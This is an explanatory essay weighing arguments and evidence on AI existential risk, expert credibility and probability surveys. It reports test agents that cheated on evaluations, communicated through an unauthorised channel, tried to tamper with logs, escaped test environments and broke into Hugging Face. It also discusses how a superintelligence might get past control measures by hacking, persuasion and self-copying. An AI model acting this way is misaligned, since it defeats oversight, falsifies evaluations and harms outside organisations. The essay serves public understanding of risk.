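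The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are so careful. It points to Grok, a chatbot built into a large social network, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and returned to service after a brief shutdown. The release was careless, but the failure was obvious within hours, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

A harder case for them is a system that understands what people want and does something else. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described models that cheated on its tests even though they were aware that users did not want this. More common sense would not fix that, and punishing the behaviour might not either, because, as Carlsmith warned, a system penalised for lying may learn only to avoid lies that people can detect. However, cheating on a test is very different from seeking power over people.

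### Safeguards: checkpoints, human failings and control

*Alignment* means making a system's goals match what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on control, which limits what a system can do whatever its goals are. Their methods include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a system access only to what it needs for its task. The AI Futures Project agrees that these methods are valuable while AI is near human level, but doubts they would hold against a much more capable system. It compares them to good passwords, which stop ordinary thieves but not a national intelligence service. It adds that spy agencies also have to worry about whether their own staff are loyal.

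An older reassurance is that humanity will have plenty of chances to stop. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. It holds that people can refuse to build the system, keep control of its resources, keep it away from weapons, avoid automating the whole economy, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023, though, he was warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

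Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after construction would stop a superintelligence, because it could get past them by hacking, persuading people and copying itself. But they define superintelligence as greatly exceeding humans in virtually every domain, so their conclusion follows partly from that definition. A system that beats people at some things and not others might well fail to get past one of these checkpoints. Carlsmith makes a similar point when he warns against assuming that every physically possible ability is available to an AI system.

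They see refusing to build the system as a better option, but this requires people to recognise the danger in time and rivals to cooperate. As evidence that rivals may not cooperate, they note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, where one co-author works. That is only weak evidence of what companies would do after a serious incident of their own.

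Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument from human frailty, according to which AI can endanger humanity only through human carelessness, malice or poor judgement, so reducing these failings would make special work on AI takeover largely unnecessary. They agree that reducing them would lower many serious risks, but working out which failings matter most may require studying takeover scenarios. And if every possible accident counts as a human failing, the argument is trivially true and gives a regulator no guidance.

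### Reversal: the step with the least evidence

The best reason for optimism about recovery is that AI depends on people. Blake Richards and colleagues, whom Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argued that AI would need humans as much as we need plants for oxygen, at least until the economy is fully automated. Carlsmith adds that chip factories cost billions of dollars and that much research needs laboratories and workers. He also expects serious failures to prompt product recalls, laws and perhaps international bans, just as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power.

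However, an AI system might spread so many copies of itself that nobody could remove them all without shutting down the internet. Society can also understand a danger and fail to stop it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were forming a consensus by the 1980s, yet emissions continued. There is almost no direct evidence on whether society could recover from an AI catastrophe, because no AI system has come close to putting recovery in doubt.

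This is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the question. The AI Futures Project objects that people in early March 2020 also dismissed a COVID pandemic as resting on unproven assumptions, and it fears that "speculative" will come to mean "safe to ignore". The asteroid example supports paying more attention to speculative risks, since astronomers had to take more measurements to resolve the uncertainty.

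### What the 2026 incidents are evidence of

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skill with a test called ExploitGym. (An agent is a program that carries out many steps of a task by itself.) *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated through an unauthorised channel. They found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, partly by trying to tamper with logs. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

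According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that its agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later concluded that the agents were trying to understand how the scorer worked. Both accounts describe agents breaking into another organisation as a means to an end, which is the kind of behaviour the goals step predicts, though neither involves a desire to rule or harm people.

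The evidence about the agents' motive warrants caution. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report thought OpenAI's terms of access were too restrictive for the company to take credit for an independent inquiry. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which is a problem because transcripts are a main source of evidence about motive. The agents also behaved differently from one another, and at least one decided not to participate after judging the activity malicious.

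The Decoder reports that Anthropic also disclosed cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to come from one company's mistake.

The incidents bear most directly on the goals step, because agents repeatedly did things their makers did not want. They also match the warning signs Carlsmith listed in 2021, including escaping containment, gaining unauthorised access and manipulating rewards. The evidence on safeguards is mixed, because isolation failed badly but people discovered the breach and reconstructed much of what happened. The July breach also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks come mainly from deployment, since these agents were still in internal testing.

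On capability, the breach shows that agents can coordinate on hacking for days, but not that they outperform the best humans across the kinds of work that bring power. It doesn't test the reversal step, because nobody permanently lost control of anything.

### How far one incident should move a credence

Under Bayes' rule, the new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Using the rule this way requires writing the credence as odds.

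Suppose a sceptic gives the goals step a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. She judges that an incident like July's is three times as likely if the step is true as if it is false. The incident then raises her odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%. To see why, imagine 100 possible worlds, with the step true in 5 and false in 95. If such an incident happens in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, it happens in 3 worlds where the step is true and 19 where it is false. She now knows she is in one of those 22 worlds, and the step is true in 3 of them.

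She should still think the step is unlikely. If she accepts Carlsmith's figures for the other five premises, the probability she gives the whole chain rises from about 0.6% to about 1.8%.

Under the same assumptions, her credence should have fallen from 5% to 2.6% if no incident had happened. There would be no incident in 2 of the 5 worlds where the step is true and in 76 of the 95 where it is false. It is inconsistent to treat an incident as evidence for the step but its absence as no evidence against it.

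Most disagreement will be about the factor of three. These agents were taking a hacking test, so a break-in is less surprising than it would be if they had been booking flights. A reader who therefore chose a factor of 1.5 would end with a credence of about 7%, while a factor of 10 would give 34%. Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. Three unrelated incidents, each with a factor of three, would raise the sceptic's credence to 59%. But if the laboratories train their agents in similar ways, one flaw could cause all three incidents, and the later ones should count for much less.

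### Signs that should change a judgement

It is best to decide what would count as evidence before a dramatic headline or a quiet year makes one answer more comfortable.

| Step | Should raise credence | Should lower credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | AI clearly beats trained teams at geopolitical forecasting; research inside AI companies speeds up sharply as AI takes over more of it | Companies automate much of their research and progress does not speed up |
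| Goals | Agents knowingly break rules during ordinary work, and continue after retraining | Cheating disappears even in new tests that developers did not train for |
| Safeguards | Agents evade monitoring for long periods; companies deploy systems they know to be unsafe | Monitors reliably catch misconduct; rival companies hold back profitable but unsafe systems |
| Reversal | Power plants and chip factories run without people; rogue copies survive attempts to remove them | Operators repeatedly shut systems down and restore services after serious failures |

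A fall in incidents is the hardest sign to interpret. Carlsmith expected more capable systems to show fewer warning signs whether or not they were safe, because they would be better at predicting what people would catch. A year with few incidents should therefore reassure a legislator only if the monitoring works. Auditors can check this by planting misconduct and seeing how much of it the company's monitors find.

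## Judging the experts who warn and the experts who reassure

Few readers can check for themselves whether a company's monitors work or whether AI research is about to speed up. At some point they have to rely on experts, and the experts disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two rival experts without becoming one herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use:

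1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each one answers the other
2. how many other experts agree with each side
3. what other experts think of their competence, including degrees and prizes
4. their interests and biases
5. how often they have been right before

Goldman thought the fifth might be the best, though a layperson can seldom get it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and doubts that evidence of this kind reliably leads non-experts to better judgements. That worry seems partly right for AI, where the tests are better at showing which testimony to discount than which expert to believe. But this limitation doesn't justify what the Reuters Institute (2026) calls "epistemic nihilism", the view that nobody can trust any source of knowledge, because a reader who applies the tests and remains undecided has still learned which statements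 to ignore.

### What each expert is expert in

"Will AI kill us all?" is several questions in one. Some are about how AI systems work, some require forecasts, and some are about how companies and governments adopt and adapt to a new technology. An expert on one of these may know little about the others.

| Expert | View in 2025 and 2026 | Field | Interest to bear in mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
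| Geoffrey Hinton | AI could cause human extinction | Neural networks, the basis of current AI | Left Google in 2023; now widely known for his warnings |
| Yoshua Bengio | Still worried about catastrophe | Neural networks | Founded a non-profit that raises money for AI safety research |
| Stuart Russell | Companies can't show that even today's systems are safe | AI theory; co-wrote the standard textbook | Founded a university centre for safe AI, which needs grants |
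| Yann LeCun | Language models won't reach human-level intelligence | Neural networks | Left Meta and started a company that uses a rival method |
| Gary Marcus | Promoters overstate what current models can do | Cognitive science | Has a readership as a critic of the AI industry |
| Arvind Narayanan | AI will spread gradually, like electricity | Computer science and technology policy | Co-wrote a book against AI hype |

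None of the six is mainly a forecaster. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun can speak with authority about what neural networks learn and how. They are well-informed amateurs on whether hospitals will adopt them or governments will act in time, questions Narayanan has studied more closely. He has no special knowledge of what happens inside the leading AI companies.

Prizes don't help much here. Hinton's Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which he shared with Bengio and LeCun, recognise outstanding work on neural networks. All three have the Turing Award, so it gives no reason to trust one over the others. A credential is also only as good as the field that grants it, and Goldman cites a critique of the mental health professions that found plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. The usual error is to trust famous people on subjects outside the field that made them famous.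 Elon Musk has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but he made his name in cars and rockets, which is no reason to trust him on the odds of extinction.

Some experts who doubt the extinction warnings are still worried about how AI is being developed and want companies held in check. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, called scepticism a counterweight to AI's growing power and argued for substantive regulation. The computer scientist Cal Newport regards superintelligence as a fairy tale, but he blames AI companies for reckless experiments in pursuit of it. Legislators would misread either man if they quoted him as a reason to do nothing.

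### Arguments a non-expert can follow

Goldman separates *esoteric* statements, which only experts can check, from *exoteric* ones, which anyone can. A claim about what a network's internal signals represent is esoteric, while Russell's main argument is mostly exoteric. He reasons that if companies cannot prove relatively weak systems safe, they have no grounds to expect much stronger ones to be safe. A reader can follow this and object, for instance, that nobody proves a car or a drug safe either. Developers test them instead, so the dispute becomes whether tests work on an AI system that may recognise that it is being tested.

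A layperson who can't assess the evidence can still follow the experts' debate. If one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer to her own, Goldman takes that as an inconclusive sign that she knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both. A written exchange, such as the one between Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project, is therefore more useful to a reader than a television debate.

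Marcus complained in February 2026 that a viral essay by Matt Shumer did not seriously address the limits of current models, according to *Gary Marcus calls out viral AI essay as alarmist 'hype'* (2026), a Business Insider report. Readers can check this complaint against the essay. The blog that reposted the report countered with Spotify's statement that its best developers had not written a line of code since December. This does count against Marcus, but it is a company's description of its own efficiency, and being able to write code is far from being able to take over the world.

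Some arguments address the language of AI warnings rather than the danger itself. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, the policy analyst Hodan Omaar objected to the phrase "God-like" AI, saying that such language conveys a narrative more than facts. She may well be right about the phrase, but describing a machine badly doesn't change how dangerous it is.

### Why a head count misleads

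Ten experts who agree can be no better evidence than one. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a reader has heard the guru, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, however many there are, even if each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

The arithmetic for expert warnings is the same as for incidents. Suppose a reader has a 10% credence that AI will escape human control, or odds of 1 to 9. She judges that a researcher is three times as likely to warn of this if it is true as if it is false. His warning moves her odds to 3 to 9, which is 25%. If a second, equally reliable researcher reaches the same conclusion through separate work, her odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. But if the second researcher would have repeated the warning whether or not it was true, her credence stays at 25%.

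Goldman also shows, less obviously, that the second researcher's agreement can be useless as evidence even if he doesn't always follow the first. He might agree only 80% of the time, but if he is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right, his agreement adds nothing. Its value depends on whether he would have caught a mistake, which he could do by running his own experiments or by listening to the first researcher's reasons and trying hard to find flaws in them.

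The signatures on the 2023 Statement can't be counted as hundreds of separate findings, because many of the signatories had read the same papers and talked to each other. Hinton and Bengio are not fully independent either. In May 2023, when Hinton was explaining his fears to a conference, Bengio told a reporter that he was "pretty much aligned" with him, according to Fortune (2023). But people with a shared background can still disagree, as LeCun did after working in Hinton's laboratory. Russell comes from a different branch of AI, so his agreement with Hinton is probably stronger evidence than Bengio's.

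*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the author met more opposition to such views than expected and found the field split on many important questions. This disagreement suggests that the specialists aren't simply following a leader, and it makes the points they do agree on more credible. But they are still a self-selected group, because people who think the danger is imaginary seldom take up AI safety as a career.

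The rule applies to reassurance too. Ten columnists who have all read *AI as Normal Technology* are closer to one source than to ten. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) includes answers from five experts. With a panel that small, the experts' reasons are more useful than the tally of their answers.

### Track records

A statement can be esoteric today and exoteric later. Goldman's example is a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Hardly anyone can check it now, but on the day, anyone there can check it by looking up. Someone who repeatedly gets such statements right must know something, especially if there were so many possible answers that a lucky guess was unlikely.

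Nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction, but the experts have made other predictions. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would outdo them within five years or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train them, so he overestimated how quickly the technology would replace people at work. In 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering questions of that kind, so he underestimated what neural networks could learn from text. LeCun's error is perhaps more awkward, because it was in his own field and his present case against language models is similar. One wrong prediction each is still far too little evidence to rank them.

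Carlsmith did better. His 2021 warning signs match the incidents of 2026, which counts in his favour, but only as a judge of how AI systems might misbehave.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Although he said only "could," readers should write down now that they will trust his sense of timing less if 2027 ends with AI systems firmly under human control.

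### Whether the warnings serve the companies

The most common criticism of the warnings is that AI companies gain from them. The 2023 editorial in Nature argued that the image of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Others think the companies want regulation, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that may ruin small rivals. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

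Warnings should lead to less regulation under the first of these theories and more under the second. Critics who switch between the two can explain anything a company does, so it is fair to ask which one they mean.

The timing gives the investment theory some support. On the day Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed with him in a public post that AI could kill all humans. Anthropic was due to go public weeks later, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic also has a brand to protect. Customers who are afraid of AI place more value on caution, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible AI company, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

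But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one, which is a strange thing to tell investors. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to fear in private, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*. Samuel Marks, who still works at Anthropic, said that more senior employees tend to be more worried (TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*). This is only testimony, since outsiders can't check private conversations. But if the fear were marketing, insiders should be calmer in private than in public, and these accounts describe the opposite.

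The theory is weakest when applied to people outside the companies. Hinton retired from Google to speak more freely. Bengio and Russell are academics, and both were still worried when MIT Technology Review interviewed them for the feature that Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduced. But they have interests too. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect. AI safety researchers face that temptation, as do researchers who study biased algorithms or AI hype. Still, a grant is a much smaller incentive than a share in a company worth $2 trillion.

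Suppose, though, that the critics are right about an executive's motive, and he would warn of disaster whether or not the danger were real. His warning is then no evidence either way, so a reader should neither raise nor lower her estimate of the danger. Critics who treat his motive as a refutation make the mistake of lowering it. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a good reason to discount the companies' praise of a drug, but it doesn't show that the drug fails. It also suggests that people should pay attention when a company publishes bad news about its own drug, and Hubinger's admission is of that kind.

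Executives who reassure should be judged the same way. Huang's dismissal of Amodei's fears is weak evidence by itself, because his company sells the chips that most advanced AI runs on and a serious slowdown would hurt its sales. Anthropic's statement, reported by Huamani, that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict is also weak evidence by itself. LeCun's doubts about language models are older than his company and plainly sincere, but he now has a financial stake in them.

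Interests also change, so the date of a quotation matters. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left the company for the second time in 2024 and started an education business. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). He was outside the leading AI companies when he gave his opinions in the years in between, but he now works for one of them.

### What a resignation proves

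Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there, two months before he would have received any of its shares, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also accused of gambling with people's lives, so he loses money if his warning hurts the company. But his post got over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), and some people value attention more than money. On balance, the resignation is good evidence that he means what he says. It is not evidence that he is right, since people have made greater sacrifices for false beliefs.

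Goldman compares experts to eyewitnesses, whose testimony a jury can assess by asking whether they were present and could see. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He was well placed to hear what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed that he was right about their own beliefs. But he was less able to know whether those beliefs are correct, because training models doesn't make anyone a forecaster.

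He posted that neither company was acting responsibly, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. International Business Times reports that he also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. A report that included only his line about everyone dying by the end of the decade would leave out the qualifications that make him more credible.

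Forlini objected that Coxon failed to say what people should do. Coxon has suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do, though that is far from a worked-out policy. In any case, a warning may be right even if the person giving it has no solution. Hinton said in 2023 that he wasn't sure there was one.

Other insiders left before him, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably already had their shares, so leaving cost them less. The number of resignations is a poor measure of opinion inside the companies, because researchers who think the work is safe stay and make no news. Some worried people even join the companies. The day after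 Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board while warning that superintelligence without better alignment would probably mean a permanent loss of control.

### Three rules for unwelcome experts

Price offers three rules of thumb for new kinds of risk: listen to experts, as far as one can identify them; expect them to say unwelcome things, since that is their job and no reason to doubt them; and remember that other people with something at stake may have their own reasons to disparage them. He thinks institutions should filter out attacks on character and motive unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Coxon's OpenAI shares do bear on that credibility, but Gizmodo's headline, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, does not, although the article itself reported fairly that he had no Anthropic shares to profit from.

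The first rule depends on tests like Goldman's to identify the experts. The second applies to reassurances as well as warnings, though Price uses it mainly for warnings. For someone who has spent ten years preparing for an AI takeover, Narayanan is the unwelcome expert. Readers can identify their own unwelcome expert by noticing whose funding they want to check first.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rockets' rubber seals fail. Their managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but gave in when NASA officials responded with scorn. The shuttle exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Boisjoly passes nearly all of Goldman's tests, since he knew the seals, had data, and stood to gain nothing from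 a delay. As Price concedes, AI is a harder case, because the engineers who warn about superintelligence haven't built it yet.

NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per shuttle launch, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated it at about 1 in 100. By the time the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

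## Reading the probability estimates

NASA could eventually compare its managers' and engineers' estimates with the outcome of 135 flights, but nobody will ever have such a record for human extinction. A reader can judge an expert's *p(doom)*, the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will bring about an extreme scenario, only by asking how the expert arrived at it. Published figures range from far below 1% to 100%. They come from surveys of AI researchers, organised forecasting exercises and individuals speaking for themselves.

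### What AI researchers answer in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 replied, according to its *FAQ*. The main question on extreme scenarios was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who saw it, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

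The other respondents saw one of two narrower versions, limited either to the next 100 years or to disasters caused by human inability to control AI. One of these had a median answer of 10%, though adding a condition can't make an outcome more likely. AI Impacts gave each person one version at random, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that a change of wording can be enough to raise an estimate from 5% to 10%.

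AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. With all three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

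The median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, but a headline saying that researchers' fear of AI had doubled would be misleading. The medians in this series have always been 5% or 10%, which suggests that people choose round numbers, so the median moves in jumps. Only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median would have been below 10% if a few in every hundred had given lower answers. The mean rose by only two percentage points. The answers were also 21 months old on publication, so they don't show how researchers reacted to the incidents of 2026.

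The spread of the estimates is more informative than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, evidently the same one, as 1%, 10% and 25%. A quarter of the respondents put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more, some as high as 100%. Hanania took this to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

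Smaller surveys also show a wide split. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more (Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*). The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university answered between 60% and 80%, others called the risk low, and a third group said too little is known for an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The three professors are colleagues, so their answers may not be independent.

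### Who answers, and what they have in mind

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the published figures would be too high. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic of the 2023 survey only as "the future of AI progress". Its best evidence against this bias is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed campaigners can't have produced the headline figure.

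That reply doesn't address selection into the profession itself. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who expect a technology to be very powerful will more easily believe it could do enormous harm. The sample also underrepresents the leading companies, whose researchers now publish less at the six venues. People at those companies have given some of the highest estimates, so the median may be lower than it would be with more of them included.

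A poll of a self-selected audience can produce almost any estimate. When researchers asked people at a Harvard event on AI risk an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. The attendees' interest in the topic was probably one reason for the high figure, but the organisers had also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and asked the question more than two years after the original survey.

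It is also unclear which outcome the respondents feared. The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that people may have put little of their probability on extinction itself. In another survey, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Both findings can be true, since a researcher may see a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about deepfakes.

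Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the question, and AI Impacts agrees that framing matters. In the 2024 survey, two questions that sound nearly alike produced median answers 56 years apart. Researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for when every occupation could be automated.

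### Why the mean and the median differ

Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%. The mean is 17.2%, higher than four of the five answers. If the most worried expert came down to 10%, the mean would fall to 3.2% and the median would stay at 1%. If the least worried expert went from 0.01% to one in a trillion, neither the mean nor the median would noticeably change.

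The arithmetic mean therefore depends mostly on the highest estimates. A geometric mean, which multiplies the five figures and takes the fifth root, is too sensitive to very low ones. It gives 0.8% here, but would drop to 0.02% if the least worried expert changed their estimate to one in a trillion.

The right average depends on what the reader wants to know. The median describes a typical respondent. The mean suits someone who thinks any of the five estimates could be right and has no idea which, because she should then weight them equally. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean was more than three times the median, so an advocate on either side could accurately quote one as the "average" and omit the other.

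Averaging cancels errors only if people err in different directions. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes how a prominent thinker's rough 5% can become the moderate position as others anchor on it or defer to it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. These models learn from human writing, which includes reports of the surveys, so their 10% shouldn't count as even one more vote.

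### A tournament and an expert panel

The best-known forecasting exercise on human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). It brought together 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions. Participants explained their estimates and could earn money by persuading one another.

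The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. In spring 2023 the Institute tried again with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned (Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Much of their disagreement came from different general views of how the world works, and facts about AI were unlikely to settle it.

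The Institute also found that the format of an answer can matter more than who gives it. When it asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

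titotal concludes that at least one of these figures must be wrong by several orders of magnitude. AI Impacts doubts that its own results suffer from the same problem. A researcher who means one in a million would probably type 0% or 1%, it argues, and not 5%. It also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures than those who haven't. Both points are reasonable, but the safest test would be to put the "1 in X" question to AI researchers.

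The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in November 2025 with 339 experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population. In spring 2026, the median expert gave this a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. When the Institute told both groups to assume rapid AI progress, their figures roughly doubled.

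The difference between these results and the tournament's doesn't show that superforecasters have become far more worried, because the tournament figures are for extinction and the new question also includes disasters that nine tenths of humanity could survive. The new question leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die, which the AI Impacts question includes.

### Individuals who name a number

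The figures that get the most attention come from individuals. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. All three estimates appear in the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

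Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). A reporter who quotes the 10% should include that caveat. Paul Christiano gave no figure and wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). His wording avoids false precision, but "meaningful" is as vague as "moderate" was in the opinion polls.

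| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
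| Expert panel, 2026 (Insider.gr) | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 (Insider.gr) | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 2.4% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% |

### The case against using the numbers

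Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should set all such estimates aside. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a number alone doesn't provide one. If the two announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. A forecaster can support an estimate to a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

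To price a driver's policy, insurers estimate the chance of an accident from a *reference class*, a set of past cases such as accidents among drivers in the same city. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

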